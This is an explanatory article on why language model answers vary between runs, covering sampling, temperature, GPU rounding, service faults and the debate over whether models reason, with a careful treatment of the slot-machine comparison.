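# Random Sampling or Reliable Reasoning: Variance in Language Model Outputs and Its Effect on User Trust

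## The slot machine comparison

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People who ask one of them the same question twice often get different answers, because the program makes random choices as it writes. Some users have concluded that using a language model is like playing a slot machine, and the comparison matters for how much anyone should rely on what a model writes.

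*The Insight Gacha*, an essay by The Dao of Bayes on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that language models are "best thought of as a slot machine; the payout is random." The word "gacha" comes from Japanese vending machines that dispense a random capsule toy when the buyer turns a crank. In video games, it refers to a system in which players spend in-game currency, which many buy with real money, on a random draw from a pool of characters or items, the most desirable of which are the rarest. The essay treats every request to a model as a draw of this kind. A hundred draws might produce 90 obvious ideas, 9 interesting ones and 1 brilliant one, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured.

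The comparison predates the essay. A post on software developer Simon Willison's blog (2023) applied it to image generators, whose users keep trying until they get a compelling picture, though seldom exactly the one they asked for.

*The Insight Gacha* contains four separate claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

One claim behind the slot machine comparison is that a model draws its outputs at random. The economist Nikos Askitas (2025) makes a version of this claim in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, where he describes using a language model as "sampling from a forecast". He is referring to the statistical models economists use to predict the next value of a series, such as a share price, from earlier values. His comparison is more favorable to language models than the slot machine comparison, because a forecast depends on the data that go into it.

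The essay also claims that the value of the outputs varies widely. It notes that models sometimes miscount the letter "b" in "blueberry" and sometimes reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Asked why the sky is blue, a model usually gives a textbook account of how air scatters light. A user who adds "explain it like I'm five" might instead hear that air is blue, which the author finds more intuitive. These examples show wide variation, but neither involves repeating the same request, as pulling a slot machine's lever again does. Counting letters and proving theorems are different tasks, and the user who asked for a child's explanation changed the request.

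The essay also claims that good outputs carry no label. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires gaming machines to display the outcome of each game accurately, so a slot machine player always knows about a win, while a reader may not know whether a model's answer is good. If someone asks for a brilliant academic paper, the essay argues, the model will supply the confident tone and precise vocabulary of one whether or not the content is true. Askitas makes the same point by noting that "The capital of France is Berlin" is as fluent as the version with Paris. He adds that false sentences of this form vastly outnumber true ones. There are 193 member states of the United Nations and about 25 million place names in the world, so roughly one possible sentence in 25 million names the right capital. However, that ratio counts every such sentence a model could write, and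 is a poor guide to what it is likely to write. A model that puts nearly all its probability on Paris will almost never answer Berlin, however many wrong towns exist.

According to the essay, the missing labels create a dilemma, because people who know enough to check a brilliant paper probably did not need a model to write it, and people who cannot check it cannot use it. This is too strong as a general rule, because checking is often much easier than producing. For example, someone who could not solve a hard sudoku can confirm a completed grid in a minute.

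The remaining claim is that a user's first few draws mislead. Users may dismiss models if they begin with an obvious failure, or believe whatever comes next if they begin with a brilliant success. Under the essay's imaginary figures, in which 90 draws in 100 are obvious, about 73% of newcomers would see only obvious ideas in their first three draws (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), while about 3% would see at least one brilliant idea and might expect more.

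The essay opens by acknowledging that language models have valuable uses, but its subject is the ways in which using them can fail. It therefore warns about a kind of mistake and does not try to estimate how often models are right.

### Basic terms

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every step it computes a probability distribution, which gives each possible next token a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. After the words "The capital of France is", "Paris" may have almost all of the probability, while after "My favourite colour is", the probability will be spread over several words. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

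One complete attempt at a task is a run. Repeated runs keep the request exactly the same, so any difference between their results comes from somewhere other than the user. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of the game Twenty Questions that lets students watch this happen. The student freezes the conversation at some point and puts the same question to the model again and again. When the question was whether the secret object was relatively small, the answer flipped between yes and no. The model justified "yes" on the ground that a person could carry the object and "no" on the ground that such objects are typically too large. The paper writes the process as

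a ~ P(a | H, q, T)

which means that the answer *a* is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the history of the conversation *H*, the current question *q* and the temperature *T*, a setting that controls how much randomness enters. The flip also mattered for the rest of the game, because each answer rules out different objects.

Variance is how much results differ between runs of the same task, which is easy to confuse with how much they differ between tasks. Suppose that two models each answer ten questions ten times, and that each gets 50 of its 100 answers right. Model A answers five of the questions correctly on every run and the other five wrongly on every run. Model B answers each question correctly on five of its ten runs. Only Model B behaves like a slot machine, because only its results vary between runs of the same question. Someone who uses Model A for a while can learn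 which questions to bring to it, but a user of Model B cannot learn from experience whether the next answer will be right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average accuracy score cannot distinguish these two cases. The blueberry and Olympiad medal examples fit Model A at least as well as Model B.

Consistency means giving the same result on repeated runs, whether that result is right or wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure a model's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the model gets the task right. The score is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds on nine runs in ten scores 0.64. Over their ten questions, Model A averages 1 and Model B averages 0.

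A reliable system dependably gives right results, both across repeated runs and across harmless changes in the request. A clock that is always ten minutes slow is consistent but not reliable, because it always shows the wrong time. Harmless changes matter because people rarely phrase a request the same way twice. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) covers how performance changes under paraphrases and new formatting, as well as whether repeated runs agree. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer service system that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". They use the word "reliability" somewhat differently, separating it from accuracy, so a weak system can score well if it behaves consistently within its limits. But a person deciding whether to act on an answer needs it to be right as well as consistent.

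### Reasoning and reliability

The slot machine comparison suggests that a model is undependable and that nothing like thought lies behind its answers. Assessing the second suggestion requires a definition of reasoning, and researchers do not agree on one. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, examined how key papers on language processing use the word and argued that their definitions do not fit how models are trained and produce text. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a model's inferences are purely statistical and look like reasoning because the training text contains patterns of human reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes that everyday human reasoning may also work by matching patterns, in which case relying on pattern matching would not rule out reasoning.

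Testing the comparison requires a definition of reasoning that does not settle the dispute in advance. For this purpose, it is enough to say that a system reasons when it reaches an answer by steps that respond to the content of the problem. A shop assistant who works out the change from a £20 note is reasoning in this sense. If the bill goes up from £13 to £14, the subtraction changes and the customer gets £6 instead of £7. The steps do not have to be conscious, correct, or the same every time. This definition is generous enough to include a pocket calculator doing long division, but it excludes a slot machine, which is the contrast that matters here.

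Under this definition, reasoning and reliability can each occur without the other. An experienced bookkeeper who works through the accounts and then checks the totals is reasoning and is reliable. A student who understands algebra but keeps dropping minus signs is reasoning but is unreliable, because each line of working follows from the problem and yet one answer in three is wrong. The multiplication table on a classroom wall is perfectly reliable but does no reasoning, since somebody else worked out the answers. Flipping a coin to decide whether to take an umbrella involves no reasoning and is unreliable.

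Critics of language models often treat evidence that a model is unreliable as evidence that its steps ignore the problem. Højer observes that models produce reasoning-like text without any guarantee of logical consistency, and *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* notes that they make errors which people with basic training usually avoid. Both observations are strong reasons not to rely on a model unchecked, but neither shows that its steps ignore the problem. A student who drops minus signs isn't necessarily guessing either.

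The Dao of Bayes, who wrote the gacha essay, seems to accept this, having written a week earlier in *Meditations on Margarine* that something "remarkably like" reasoning emerges as language models grow. The later complaint about random payouts is best read as being about reliability. There is also some evidence that reliability improves more slowly than capability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

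### Three properties of a slot machine

Gambling regulators define slot machines precisely enough to make the comparison with language models testable. The Nevada Gaming Control Board defines a game of chance as one in which randomness determines all outcomes over a period of continuous play. Rules of this kind imply three properties of an ordinary slot machine, each of which a language model may or may not have.

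A slot machine's odds do not depend on what the player asks. In Ontario, the gambling regulator AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* standards require a game to use a random source to select from the complete set of possible outcomes. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Policies for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2012) explains that a similar rule is meant to give each player the same opportunity to obtain every winning or losing combination. Players can choose how much to bet, but they cannot tell the machine what they need. The formula from the Twenty Questions game suggests that a language model is different, because it includes the question *q*, and an equivalent formula for a slot machine would not. Still, a model's distribution of answers could shift with the wording of a question for superficial reasons. The useful test is to change the content of a problem and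 see whether the likely answers change as the new problem requires.

A player's skill does not affect the outcome of a slot machine. The Tasmanian Liquor and Gaming Commission's *Tasmanian Gaming Machine Standards* (2025) forbid any component of physical skill. Nevada allows games of skill and "hybrid" games that mix skill with chance, but the machine must prominently display a notice that skill affects the outcome. Skill would matter with a language model if people who know the subject, or who word their requests better, got good answers more often. In a comment on LessWrong, The Dao of Bayes maintained that Claude gives useful answers to people who ask intelligent questions and do not believe the first reply. That is one user's experience, but if it holds generally, a language model is closer to Nevada's hybrid games than to a slot machine.

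Slot machine players cannot improve their odds by spending longer on one pull. In Nevada every possible outcome must be available when a play begins, and the New Zealand Gazette's *Gaming Machine Technical Requirements* require results to be unpredictable and statistically independent, so earlier spins do not help either. Tasmania requires the reels to turn for at least three seconds, but a thirty-second spin would have the same odds. Players can improve their chance of winning at least once only by pulling again. Separate runs of a language model can be independent in the same way, since the model keeps no memory between requests unless the software sends it the earlier conversation. Succeeding at least once in many runs therefore does not distinguish a model from a slot machine, which also pays out eventually to someone who keeps playing. To distinguish them, a test has to measure whether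 a model is right more often when it takes more steps before answering within a single run.

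## Where the variation in answers comes from

Most of the variation between runs arises because the software is designed to make a random choice at every token. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic add more variation, even when a user turns the random choice off. Some differences that users put down to luck have other causes, such as a reworded request or a fault in the service.

### One step of generation

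A language model takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The better a token fits as a continuation, the higher its score. Scores can be any number, including negative ones, so the software converts them into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

In this formula, z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and exp is the exponential function, which turns every score into a positive number. Dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software then draws one token in what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls a "weighted random choice process". The model computes new scores for the longer text and the software draws again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 draws.

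Suppose that only three tokens are possible and that their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The first token therefore has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%. Other temperatures spread the same scores differently (some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding):

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
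|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

The first token is 2.7 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. Temperature doesn't change the tokens' ranking, so lowering it makes answers more consistent but not necessarily better. If the right token in this example were the one with a score of 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would halve the chance of picking it, from 24% to 12%.

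Temperature affects whole answers as well as single tokens. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had models choose travel destinations for six combinations of airport and type of traveler, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. In all six, as temperature rose, the variety of destinations increased and the five most popular destinations received a smaller share of the choices.

Other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen limit. In an example from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 leaves only A and B in the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, as AWS's *Request and Response* explains. These cuts matter because small risks add up over a long answer. If every draw had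 a 0.1% chance of producing a nonsensical token, about 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one.

The most drastic cut is greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. Users normally ask for it by setting the temperature to 0. The temperature formula would then divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw. Another way to make runs repeatable is to keep the draw but fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

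### How one token can change an answer

Each token the software picks becomes part of the text the model uses to compute its next scores, so an early choice can affect everything after it. In the Twenty Questions exercise, the model wrote either "yes" or "no" and then justified whichever word it had written. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper that argues against making language models deterministic, gives the example of a sentence in which "eggs" and "butter" are almost equally likely to come next. If the sentence were part of a recipe, "eggs" might lead to an omelette and "butter" to shortbread.

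Long answers almost never come out word for word the same when the software draws each token at random. Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, only about 37% of 100-token answers would use the most likely token throughout, and fewer than 1% of 500-token answers would.

Many differences between runs have little effect on the substance of an answer. A model may begin with "Certainly" on one run and "Sure" on the next, then give the same information. A difference matters more when it changes the answer to a yes-or-no question or the method used to solve a problem. Counting distinct texts therefore overstates how much a model's answers vary in substance.

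### Why answers still differ at temperature 0

Greedy decoding does not sample randomly, so identical requests should produce identical text, but often they do not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025), explains why.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. For example, a machine that rounds every result to three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004, and round it to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But if the machine added the two 4s first, it would then add 8 to 1,000 and round the result to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order can still change the total. In He's test, randomly shuffling eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero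 produced 102 different totals.

Rounding alone does not explain why the order of addition would change from one run to the next. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, divide their work among many cores, but the operations that a model uses to compute its scores combine the cores' results in a fixed order, so the same workload always gives the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. The lab disputes a common theory that the order depends on which core finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in these terms, and the lab quotes its wording.

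According to the lab, the server's workload changes from one run to the next. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, because this is faster than handling them one by one. The fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. When there are many requests, each core can do all the additions for one request. When there are only a few, some cores would be idle, so the software may split the additions for one request among several cores and then combine their subtotals. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits of the total. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that small difference can change which one scores highest.

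*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the cause of the variation as "not stochastic, but numerical", meaning that no step in the calculation is random. The variation still looks random to users, who cannot know how many other people are sending requests at the same time.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. The 992 responses that mentioned Queens must have split many more times later on, because the most common answer appeared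 only 78 times.

The lab then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, producing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement. The lab attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimized code.

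This result weakens one part of the slot machine comparison. Gambling regulators require slot machines to be random, but a language model can work without any randomness. The provider chooses to draw tokens at random and to favor speed over exact repeatability. Removing both sources of variation would make a model consistent, but not necessarily reliable.

Rounding also seems to change the text of answers much more often than it changes whether they are right. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave a small Qwen model 256 school mathematics problems at temperature 0, then switched to different software for attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a text to one another. The switch changed the text of 55% of the answers, whereas rerunning the same software changed fewer than 1%. The model answered 90.2% of the problems correctly with one version and 92.6% with the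 other. The two error rates add up to about 17%, so at most about 17% of the problems could have changed between right and wrong, in either direction.

Rounding is more likely to affect longer answers. Reasoning models are particularly exposed because they write out their working before they answer, and a small early difference can lead to a different line of working. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the probabilities for the next word were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. They ran two small reasoning models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On competition mathematics problems, the length of the answer to the same problem had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across these combinations. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed almost all of the variation.

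*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has the least effect on models whose token probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and on models that give short answers. Rounding is therefore much less likely to change a one-word answer about the capital of France than 20 pages of algebra.

### Differences that users may mistake for luck

A model computes its scores from all the text it receives, so rewording a request changes the probabilities before any sampling. The customer service system that fails on "end my plan" might fail every time, but a customer who happened to use that wording would think it was bad luck.

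Users can mistake random variation for an effect of their wording. Someone who gets a bad answer, rewords the request and then gets a good one will probably credit the new wording. But if the original request succeeds half the time, sending it again unchanged would have had a 50% chance of working. To find out whether the wording made a difference, the user would have to try each version several times and compare the success rates.

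Conversation history affects the answer, as wording does. Chat services normally send the earlier messages to the model along with the latest one, so the same question is a different request at the end of a long conversation than at the start of a new one. Two colleagues comparing answers may believe they asked the same thing when one of them had first discussed the subject for an hour.

Users also have no control over changes to the service. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

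On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, because the tool sometimes took so long that it seemed frozen. The company announced the change inside the product, but most users kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7. On March 26, it released an update that was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away, but a bug caused the software to keep deleting it at every later turn of the conversation. The model lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

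The last change was to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service sends to the model with each request. On April 16, Anthropic added a line, never shown to users, that limited most final replies to 100 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but one test in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

These faults were hard to tell apart from chance. Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic writes that the first reports were "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". Its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. An individual user was even less likely to identify them, because someone who tries ten tasks before and after a 3% drop would lose less than one success on average.

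A fault can also affect the choice of tokens directly. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One bug gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. The software news site InfoQ reported that problems affected up to 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour.

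In the same report, Anthropic denied that it ever lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load. This is compatible with Thinking Machines Lab's finding that a busy server may round differently and so produce different text. Rounding does not favor wrong tokens over right ones.

### Which controls users still have

Chat app users rarely see a temperature setting. Developers using a programming interface (API) used to be able to set temperature and top-p on most models, but providers have been withdrawing these settings from reasoning models.

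Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* strongly recommended that developers not change temperature, top-p or top-k. For the next version, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* warns that the service ignores any custom values. TechDevNotes (2026), which tracks changes to developer documentation, dates the official withdrawal of the settings to July 21, 2026. A developer who still sends a temperature of 0 may wrongly believe that greedy decoding is on. Google tells developers to remove the old settings from their requests.

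Anthropic also tightened its restrictions in stages. In 2025, it told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would accept either temperature or top-p, but not both. With Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, changing either setting from its default produces an error, according to LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to different providers' models. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* adds that developers cannot switch off the model's reasoning or set a fixed token budget for it.

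OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings either, according to a table a developer posted in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a discussion on the company's forum. The table lists GPT-5.2 as an exception that accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none".

Reasoning effort is the main setting that remains. It influences how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI added a "max" level with the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends Gemini's version, the thinking level, as a way to "control output determinism". It also suggests a schema, which forces answers into a fixed format.

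Neither an effort setting nor an output schema fully replaces temperature. Changing the effort changes how many tokens the model writes, but the model still samples them randomly. A schema can require an answer to be either "approve" or "reject", which stops the phrasing from varying, but the model may still approve an application on one run and reject it on the next.

Users can still choose their wording and start a new conversation to clear the history. Developers can also request a dated version of a model, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", so that a newer model does not replace it without their knowledge. Developers who used the API directly would also have avoided the faults of March and April 2026, which Anthropic found affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API.

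Users have the most control when they run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own hardware. They can set the temperature, top-p and seed, and can make answers exactly repeatable if they accept slower output. Thinking Machines Lab used such a model to produce its 1,000 identical answers.

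## Whether a random procedure can reason

Language models draw their tokens at random, and some critics conclude that they therefore cannot reason. Askitas comes close to this when he writes that using one "is not conversing with a mind". Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A language model chooses each token at random.
2. If a procedure makes its choices at random, its conclusion is random.
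3. A random conclusion does not depend on the content of the problem.
4. Reasoning requires a conclusion that depends on the content of the problem.
5. Therefore, language models do not reason.

Premise 1 is true whenever sampling is on, and premise 4 follows from the definition of reasoning as steps that respond to the problem. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, where the word "random" changes meaning. In premise 1 it means that the software draws from a set of probabilities, but in premise 3 it means that the result is unrelated to the question, as with a coin toss. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 99.9% is random in the first sense, but its answer depends heavily on the question.

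### A random test for prime numbers

Premise 2 is not true in general. The Miller-Rabin test, which computers use to check whether a large number is prime, makes random choices and still reaches dependable conclusions.

To test 91, for example, the computer picks a random whole number from 1 to 90, raises it to the 45th power and finds the remainder after dividing by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would always be 1 or 90. Picking 2 leaves a remainder of 57, which proves that 91 is not prime (it is 7 × 13). Picking 9 leaves a remainder of 1, so 91 passes that round. It would pass with 18 of the 90 possible picks. Some other numbers need a few extra steps.

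A prime number passes every round. A composite (non-prime) number passes a round with a probability of at most 1/4, so its chance of passing ten independent rounds is at most (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. Although the picks are random, the result depends on the number being tested. Testing 97 instead of 91 changes the answer to "prime".

This calculation needs two guarantees that language models lack. The 1/4 limit on the chance of error applies to every composite number, and each round's fresh pick makes its chance of error independent of the other rounds. Repeated runs of a language model also draw their tokens separately, but they all use the same model and so share the same gaps in what it has learned. Suppose a quarter of a model's answers are wrong. Ten runs would all be wrong on about one question in a million if every question had a 1/4 chance of error, but on 25% of questions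 if the model always failed on the same ones.

Disagreement is also less informative with a language model than with a randomized primality test, where a single failed round proves that the number is composite. If one of a model's ten answers differs from the rest, the difference proves nothing unless someone can check the answer.

### Wording, method and conclusion

A model can vary in how it words an answer, in the method it uses and in the conclusion it reaches. Multiplying 17 by 24 shows the difference, because there are several ways to do it:

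- 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408
- 24 × 10 + 24 × 7 = 240 + 168 = 408
- 17 × 25 − 17 = 425 − 17 = 408
- 34 × 12 = 408 (doubling 17 and halving 24)

A model that chose among these routes at random would show different working on each run and still always answer 408. It might also write "The answer is 408" on one run and "17 times 24 makes 408" on the next. Someone who only needs the product can ignore both kinds of variation. The answer itself varies if the model sometimes miscalculates 17 × 4 as 58 and gets 398.

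Choosing a method at random can affect the conclusion when some methods are more error-prone than others. But some steps leave more room for choice than others. A model can reasonably begin a multiplication in several ways, but once it has written "340 + 68 =", only one continuation is right, and a capable model will assign it nearly all the probability.

### The sceptics' case

The best arguments that language models don't reason do not depend on randomness. One is that people readily mistake fluent text for thought. Askitas points to ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. It did little more than repeat users' own words back to them, yet users had strong emotional reactions to it.

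A language model first learns by predicting the next token in existing text, which rewards likely continuations rather than true ones. According to *The Insight Gacha*, a model therefore "says what everyone usually says". Askitas accepts that models write sentences nobody has written before, but compares these to the new numbers in a statistical forecast, which stay close to the pattern of the old ones. He argues that a model cannot anticipate a truly new idea, just as no forecast from past share prices could have predicted Volkswagen's fall of nearly 30% after it admitted cheating on emissions tests in 2015. This example only weakly supports his claim, because a human analyst with only the share prices would have missed the fall too.

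The most testable argument is that models fail when someone alters a familiar problem. MalwareTech's *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too*, a blog post from August 2025, describes trying this with an old puzzle. A traveler must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time, without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. Early models could recite the solution but gave nonsensical answers when a lion replaced the wolf. Later models solved the lion version but failed on versions where the boat could carry everything at once.

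Developers fixed those failures too, and the post's author suspects they used narrow patches. The post doesn't report how many models or attempts were involved. The suspicion is hard to test, since a critic could attribute any later success to another patch.

### The Apple papers

Two papers by researchers at Apple tested altered problems more systematically. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested were generally less accurate on these versions than on the originals. Accuracy also varied between sets of versions, by more than 12 percentage points for the small model Gemma2-9B.

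The researchers then added irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were copying the reasoning steps in their training data rather than reasoning.

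Sampling cannot explain these mistakes, because the researchers used greedy decoding. The results varied between versions of a problem, not between repeated runs of the same version. The paper's interpretation, if right, would apply equally to a model with no randomness.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks needs at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but models began to fail at around eight, and accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero. As the models approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, even though the puzzles were harder.

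Two other results from the paper seem especially damaging. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The researchers thought this might be because examples of the puzzle were rare in the training data. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated the paper as further evidence that models do not reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training data.

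Critics mostly challenged Apple's interpretation of its results. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which thanks Claude Opus for most of the writing, argued that the tests did not distinguish reasoning from "typing" out long answers, and that Apple had not checked that every puzzle had a solution. Length limits are a weak explanation for the failures at eight disks, because the models could write up to 64,000 tokens, or about 250 per move. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a Spanish research team had repeated and extended the main experiments, largely confirming Apple's observations but disputing what they meant.

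*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a better explanation for the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. It shuffled the labels on ten disks, so that memorized solutions would not help, and asked for increasingly long sequences of moves. Accuracy collapsed again, but it followed the curve that the paper predicted by assuming that small random errors accumulate. For example, a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete 31 moves about 73% of the time and 255 moves about 8% of the time. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm did not help, since the models were failing to carry out the steps, not to find them. It does not explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why Claude went wrong so early in the river crossing.

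*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine kinds of puzzle and to newer models such as Kimi K2 Thinking, and again reported limits as the puzzles grew more complex.

### Later results on altered problems

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found weaknesses in the 2024 paper when they retested 20 of its models with statistics that allowed for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy on the new versions of the questions. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and the harder arithmetic accounted for four of the eight changes. With only 100 original questions, the analysis could have missed small but real declines, and it did not cover the effect of irrelevant details.

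*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, tested the effect of those details again in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy fell much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added detail was irrelevant and approved only 117 of the questions. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. One rejected question gave a product's price and added that it had been on sale for €12 the month before, which could leave a reader unsure which price to use.

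The GPT-4o result is particularly informative because the post used a version from August 2024, so the improvement must come from the choice of questions rather than later progress. However, 117 questions is a small sample, and the checkers often disagreed about borderline cases. Ambiguity also does not explain the mistake about Oliver's fruit well, since the smaller kiwis should still be counted.

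Newer models are much better at planning problems, which resemble Apple's puzzles. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks, such as rearranging blocks and delivering packages, and checked every plan with software. They then replaced all the meaningful names, such as "drive" and "truck", with random strings that gave no hint about what to do. They compared the models with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a 2023 competition.

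| System | Tasks solved with normal names | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Without the familiar words, GPT-4.1 lost all its successes, as the sceptics would predict, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its successes. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight kinds of task from their structure, so memory may have helped there. On the other four, which it never recognized, it lost only seven successes in total. Models also found some plans more than 200 steps long, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on how far they can reason.

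MalwareTech also asked in the post, "Where are all the major LLM discoveries?" That was a fair challenge in August 2025, but models have since met it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The problem was still open, so the training text contained no accepted proof for the model to repeat.

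### What next-token prediction leaves open

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, distinguishes the goal of a training process from what the process produces. In Alexander's view, the argument from training confuses the two by assuming that a system trained to predict text can do nothing more. Evolution shaped human brains by favoring survival and reproduction, but people doing arithmetic are not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training favors whatever internal process predicts text well. Memorizing "408" would be enough to complete "17 × 24 =" if that problem appeared often in the training text, but completing problems that never appeared requires some way of multiplying.

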